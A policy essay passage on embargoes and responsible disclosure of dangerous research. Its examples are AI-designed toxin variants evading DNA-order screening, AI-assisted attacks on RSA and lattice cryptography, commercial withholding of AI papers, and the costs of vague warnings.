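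Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz involved defenders early. In 2023 they began to test whether AI tools that design proteins could disguise toxins from the software that checks DNA orders. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and the software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on updates before publishing the full study in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after they started. The updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work as toxins.

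The sequences and the more sensitive methods are still secret. Anyone who wants them has to apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks each applicant's identity and reasons. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release material that stops being dangerous.

Although this was a biological threat, the remedy spread like a software patch. A few organisations write the screening tools, and each update protects every customer who uses them. How quickly a fix can spread therefore seems a better guide to the length of an embargo than the scientific field. However, the update does nothing about DNA companies that don't screen orders. The researchers also worked only on computers, so they don't know how many of the disguised proteins would have been toxic.

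### Attacks on cryptography

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. It relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the primes that multiply to produce it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor such keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

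A long embargo on these findings would have protected very few people. The fix was to use a longer key, and US government standards had stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. People still using them had ignored more than a decade of warnings and were unlikely to switch during a few more months of embargo.

The forgery also takes about four billion queries, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take 46 days. Others were already approaching keys of this size. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that in September an Anthropic researcher had used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number, 16 days after the previous record.

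Anthropic published a different attack in full, including demonstration code. It targets HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic says the attack, which a researcher developed with Mythos Preview, halves HAWK's effective key size. This cuts the work of breaking HAWK by far more than half, because each bit removed from the key halves the remaining work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the company told the US government, industry partners and HAWK's designers before publishing.

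HAWK was still a candidate in a standards competition, so publication exposed few users, if any, and warned the judges before they chose. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview itself restricted.

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new standards for resisting quantum computers. It shared the results with outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on November 16 and published them on November 30. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, the attack shows that making the systems larger in a certain way adds less security than people had believed. Against even the smallest versions of the current standards, the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, on a kind of computer that nobody has built. The best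 earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical.

Defenders therefore had nothing urgent to repair during those two weeks. The delay was useful mainly because it let independent experts check the work and explain how little it changed, but it became less useful once rumours began to spread. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't see why Anthropic kept waiting once people were talking, since nobody was in imminent danger (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). He seems right about those last days, when silence protected nobody and left people to imagine something worse.

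### Safety embargoes and commercial ones

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers described a tougher approval process intended to protect the company's competitive position. They said it had also become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

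A hold like this resembles a short patent without the disclosure that a patent requires. A safety embargo should give the details to people who can fix the problem and end when they have fixed it, as Microsoft's did. A standard six-month hold on every strategic paper isn't tied to any fix.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is withholding research for commercial or safety reasons. A paper on a better training method might help both competitors and criminals, so a company can have both motives at once. The best evidence would be the withheld paper itself, and the company could claim to be acting for safety whatever its motives.

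Outsiders may also mistake a real safety concern for a commercial motive. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, complains that the lattice episode took security staff away from useful work. That time was lost, but Anthropic's own announcement said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, which would tend to reduce alarm.

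It would help to know who received the details and when. A company could leave a dated copy with an outside body, state what would end the embargo, and disclose whether its own products use the finding in the meantime. A company also deserves more trust if it eventually publishes results that embarrass it than if its embargoed papers all turn out to be flattering.

The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI passes part of this test. Both companies told the US government, and neither gains much over the other by staying silent. But they are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the public can't tell how long they have already waited.

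### What secrecy costs other researchers

Embargoes slow down people who have no interest in the dangerous application. Aaronson wanted to see the lattice paper because its algorithm might advance quantum computing in general. The experience with Celera's gene data suggests researchers may never make up time lost this way.

An embargo can also delay findings that help people choose safer designs. Anthropic's lattice papers also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may be harder to attack. The two-week delay did little harm, but over a year or two engineers might have built many more systems on the weaker, structured lattices.

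Secrecy also makes laboratories repeat one another's work. One run in Anthropic's cryptography research cost about $100,000, The Decoder reports, and people then spent several hundred hours checking the results. Failed attacks may be the most wasteful to keep secret, since every other laboratory will try them again. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Sharing this would save attackers some time, but it would also help defenders choose a replacement for a broken system.

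Finally, outsiders can't correct errors in findings they can't see. The botulinum case shows how a mistaken belief that something is dangerous can persist while the findings are withheld. Mistaking a real danger for a harmless one would be worse. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they are withholding pose no immediate threat to the public, but independent researchers can't check this without the details.

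### Announcing a result without the details

A company can also announce that a finding exists but keep the method secret. The cryptographer Yu Yu recommends this for any practical attack, followed by a grace period in which people can move to safer systems (Tangermann, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, 2026). The US government did roughly this on December 2, when it disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use but did not name the systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

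Even so, such statements reveal something about the withheld findings. The joint statement three days later added that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that two companies found them with AI, and that the new post-quantum standards don't share them. A foreign laboratory can infer that it should search the older methods those standards replace, and that the search is likely to succeed.

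Knowing that a problem has a solution can be very valuable. Few people would spend $100,000 on a problem that experts consider hopeless, but many would if a rival had just solved it. Announcing a solution helps others most when the target is narrow and success is easy to recognise, as with factoring a number. It helps much less when the target is broad or an attack also needs rare practical skills. For example, someone who hears that disguised toxins can pass DNA screening still doesn't know which ones would, or how to make them.

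A published hash can reveal the text it was meant to hide. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the lattice paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono used Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. Anthropic's hashes of unpatched software flaws need the same protection if the hashed text is short or predictable.

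Whether to announce a finding depends on how much the announcement speeds up attackers and defenders. Suppose that, without an announcement, an attacker needs ten years on average to find a weakness, with the same chance of success each day, and defenders would replace the system in five years anyway. The attacker has a 39% chance of finding the weakness before the system is replaced. If an announcement cuts the attacker's average to two years and defenders now finish in one, the chance is still 39%, because both sides have become five times as fast. With the same two-year average for the attacker, the chance rises to 63% if defenders need two years and falls to 22% if they need six months.

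Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, but governments can't easily migrate that fast. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. A finding that two companies made within months is unlikely to stay secret that long.

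Another reason to warn people early is that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026). Replacing a weak encryption method protects future messages but not those already recorded, so each day that people keep using the old method adds to what an attacker could eventually read, even if nobody finds the attack for years.

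Vague warnings can also do harm. Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, rumours led Germany's cybersecurity agency to investigate a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. Speculation continued even after the government's later announcement, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) attributes it to the lack of details. By December 6, bitcoin, which also depends on cryptography, had fallen below $41,000, half its price a month earlier, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Still No Method, and Bitcoin Has Halved* (2026). Encryption fears probably explain only part of such a large fall.

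A good warning includes what to replace, how soon, and which alternatives are still safe. Naming the affected system helps attackers as well as defenders, so a company may have good reason to delay naming it. A list of safe alternatives reveals much less to attackers, and people need it before they can start switching.
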